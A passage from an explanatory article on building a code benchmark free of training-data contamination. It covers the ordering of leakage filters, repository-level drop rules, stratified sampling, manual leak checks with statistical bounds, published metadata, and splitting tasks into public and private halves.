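| 6. Remove duplicates within the set | 10,800 | 640,000 | |
| 7. Create up to five tasks per repository | 10,800 | | 49,000 |
| 8. Check each prompt and hidden passage | 10,000 | | 42,000 |
| 9. Sample within strata | 600 | | 1,800 |

The first step uses only GitHub's metadata. All candidates are newer than the crawl, so if any of their IDs are in the index, the candidate list is wrong. The team drops all 3,100 forks, since a fork's original is usually also a candidate if it is new enough. It also drops 1,700 tutorials, homework projects and collections of other people's code, as *Code2Bench* (2025) did.

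In the second step, the team checks whether any commit in each candidate's history appears among the index's `commit_id` values. A match means the candidate contains the exact version Hugging Face crawled, perhaps because someone moved the project to a new account. This check misses projects that split off before that version and re-uploads without history, but comparing file contents in the fourth step should reveal many of those.

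Filters that test each file separately remove the same files in any order, so the team can run the ones that need the least compute first. Here the exact check, which needs only one table lookup per file, removes 210,000 files and shrinks the compute-heavy near-copy search by more than a fifth.

Some filters depend on the order in which they run. The team drops a repository if too many of its files match the index, so it has to set aside vendored files before calculating that share. Otherwise a project with 40 files of its own and 60 from a vendored library would look 60% copied. Exact and near-copies also have to count towards the same total. If 8 of a project's 100 files are exact copies and 4 more are near-copies, the share is 12%, but two separate checks would give 8% and 4%.

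The team leaves the vendored files in the repository, where the retrieval program can still use them, because the developer had them too. It also keeps vendored files in the index, since a model can learn from them as it can from any other file.

The team has to run the leakage checks before it removes duplicates within the test set. Two candidate files can be near-copies of each other even though only one is similar enough to an indexed file to match. If the team removed duplicates first, it might keep the other one and miss the match. It therefore checks every file in a group of near-copies and drops the whole group if any of them matches.

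The team then creates the tasks, rolls each project back to before the hidden code appeared, and drops any task whose answer someone had only moved, not written. Finally, it searches the index for each hidden passage and the lines around it, to find functions copied into longer files. This search takes the most computation because it has to read the files' full text, so the team runs it last and only on the 49,000 tasks. The corpus stores files by language, so the team can search only the three languages it needs.

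A faulty search can miss duplicates and make a benchmark look clean. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended, and that Hugging Face discovered this while building the next version. To test its own search, the team takes 300 indexed files, leaves 100 unchanged, edits a few lines in another 100, and renames most variables in the rest. It then runs all 300 through the pipeline as if they were candidates. If the search finds 100, 94 and 35 of them respectively, the team knows that copies with renamed variables are the main remaining risk.

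### Does one copied file disqualify a repository?

The team always removes a file that matches the index, but it also has to decide what to do with the rest of the repository. CrossCodeEval dropped every repository with at least one exact match. The argument for a strict rule is that knowing part of a project helps a model with the rest. For this reason, *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which screened an agent's training tasks for overlap with SWE-bench Verified, treats overlap at the repository level as decisive. It also checked for shared task IDs and found none, but this was weak evidence because its sources used incompatible formats. The repository check found one shared project, Flask.

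Wu and colleagues also found that new repositories can reuse code written before a model's training cut-off. This reuse explained 90.3% of the cases in which their test wrongly indicated that a model had trained on a repository created after its cut-off. One such repository was a business application built on existing code for the Spring framework.

But a strict rule removes mostly large projects. If each file independently has a 1% chance of matching the index, a project with n files has no match with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 files and 13% for 200. Copied files tend to come in groups, so the real difference would be smaller, but the test set would still be mostly small projects.

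The team decides to drop a repository if more than 10% of its own files match. If 5% to 10% match, the team checks `repo_ids`. Matches with ten different libraries suggest ordinary copying, so the team removes only those files. Ten matches with the same project suggest that the candidate was derived from it, so the team drops the whole repository. These thresholds are judgement calls, so the team should also report how many repositories would remain at 5% and 20%.

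### Sampling after filtering

After filtering, the team samples from the 10,000 repositories that remain, taking 100 from each of six strata and three tasks from each repository. If it sampled 100 per stratum before filtering, it might end up with 61 repositories in one stratum and 33 in another.

A smaller team can save work by putting the candidates in each stratum in random order and filtering them one by one until 100 have passed. If each repository passes or fails independently of the others, this is equivalent to filtering everything and then sampling. The team still has to check for duplicates between repositories and replace each repository it drops with the next candidate that passes.

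Even a simple filter can greatly change the mix. When Katzy and colleagues removed exact duplicates from The Heap, Java's share of the files rose from 7% to 16%, while C's fell from 17% to 9%. The team compares the candidates with the repositories that passed:

| Stratum | Share of the 20,000 candidates | Share of the 10,000 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Python, small | 28% | 34% |
| Python, large | 12% | 12% |
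| Java, small | 13% | 14% |
| Java, large | 12% | 8% |
| TypeScript, small | 20% | 21% |
| TypeScript, large | 15% | 11% |

The share of large projects fell from 39% to 31%. The stratum weights correct for this, but not for changes within a stratum. If half of the large Java candidates used Spring but only a quarter of the remaining ones do, the test underrepresents a common kind of Java work. The team also compares frameworks, stars and project age within each stratum. If the shift is large, the team can divide the stratum further or narrow its claim.

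### Checking 300 tasks by hand

The filters miss some leaks, so the team draws 300 of the 1,800 tasks at random for people to inspect. Reviewers see the prompt, the answer, the most similar passages in the index and the results of a web search. Suppose they find no leaks. If the true leakage rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

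The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or 18 of the 1,800 tasks. If a model scored 40 points higher on leaked tasks than on clean ones, a 1% leak would add 0.4 points to its overall score. Reviewers inspect only about 50 tasks in each stratum, so finding no leaks in a stratum rules out only leak rates above about 6%.

The bound also covers only leaks that reviewers can recognise. They can identify a copied function or an answer in the prompt, but they can't tell whether a file is in a closed training set or matches a deleted repository. They will also miss some recognisable leaks, and if they catch only 70% of them, the bound rises to 1.4%. The team can measure the catch rate by mixing known leaks into the sample without telling the reviewers.

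OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, shows how much reviews can differ. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark as a result. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed. A leakage check that reviews only flagged tasks would have the same limitation, so it has to sample from the tasks that passed as well.

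If reviewers find a leak, the team should find out why the filters missed it, fix the filters, rerun them on all tasks and draw a new sample. Deleting only the leaked task is not enough, because other tasks may have leaked the same way. With one leak among 300, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 1.6%.

### What to publish

Few benchmarks document such checks. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks and found that 79.8% did not address contamination and 67.1% did not report removing duplicates. These figures are based on what the papers mention, so some builders may have done the work without describing it, but readers can't rely on checks that aren't documented.

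The team publishes a record like this for each task:

```json
{
  "task_id": "java-large-0417",
  "repo_id": 1043558210,
  "context_commit": "9f2c41d0...",
  "answer_commit": "b70e8a53...",
  "file_path": "src/main/java/store/OrderQueue.java",
  "stratum": "java-large",
  "stack_v3_full": {"exact": false, "near": false, "passage": false},
  "the_heap": {"exact": false, "near": true, "passage": false},
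  "closed_training_sets": "unknown"
}
```

The prompt uses the project as it stood at the first commit, and the answer comes from the second. This task has a near-copy in The Heap. The team labels the task instead of deleting it because the team's claim concerns only The Stack v3. Someone testing a model trained on copyleft code can use the label to filter the task out. Katzy and colleagues describe similar filtering by training set in their instructions for The Heap.

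The team also publishes the table of steps, the reasons for each removal, the mix before and after filtering, and the results of the planted-copy test and the hand check. To repeat the work, others need the exact settings, including the version of the index (which changes as owners opt out), the version of the detection tool, the normalisation rules, the shingle length, the similarity threshold and the 10% rule.

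The claim also needs an expiry date. The team releases the benchmark on 1 December 2026 and promises to recheck the claim by 1 June 2027, or sooner if a new version of The Stack appears. The next crawl will probably include most of the test repositories, and the benchmark would then be held out only for older models.

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders look for errors, but it also makes the tasks easier to train on. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and having developers filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique markers placed in benchmark files. These measures protect only the team's own files. The original code is still on GitHub without a canary string, so a crawler can collect the answers without finding the benchmark. Having programmers write new tasks privately, as OpenAI also suggests, avoids this problem, but it is expensive and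 the tasks may not resemble real projects.

The team compromises by publishing the tasks from half of the repositories and withholding the rest. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a competition with 1,764 completion points, divided into practice, public and private sets that share no repositories. The team assigns repositories to the two halves at random within each stratum, so the halves should be about equally difficult. If a later model does much better on the public half, its developers may have trained on the published tasks. With 900 tasks in each half and scores near 40%, the difference has a standard error of at least 2.3 points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

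Both halves may have leaked even if their scores are equal, because all the code came from public repositories. So the private half needs the same expiry date as the public one.
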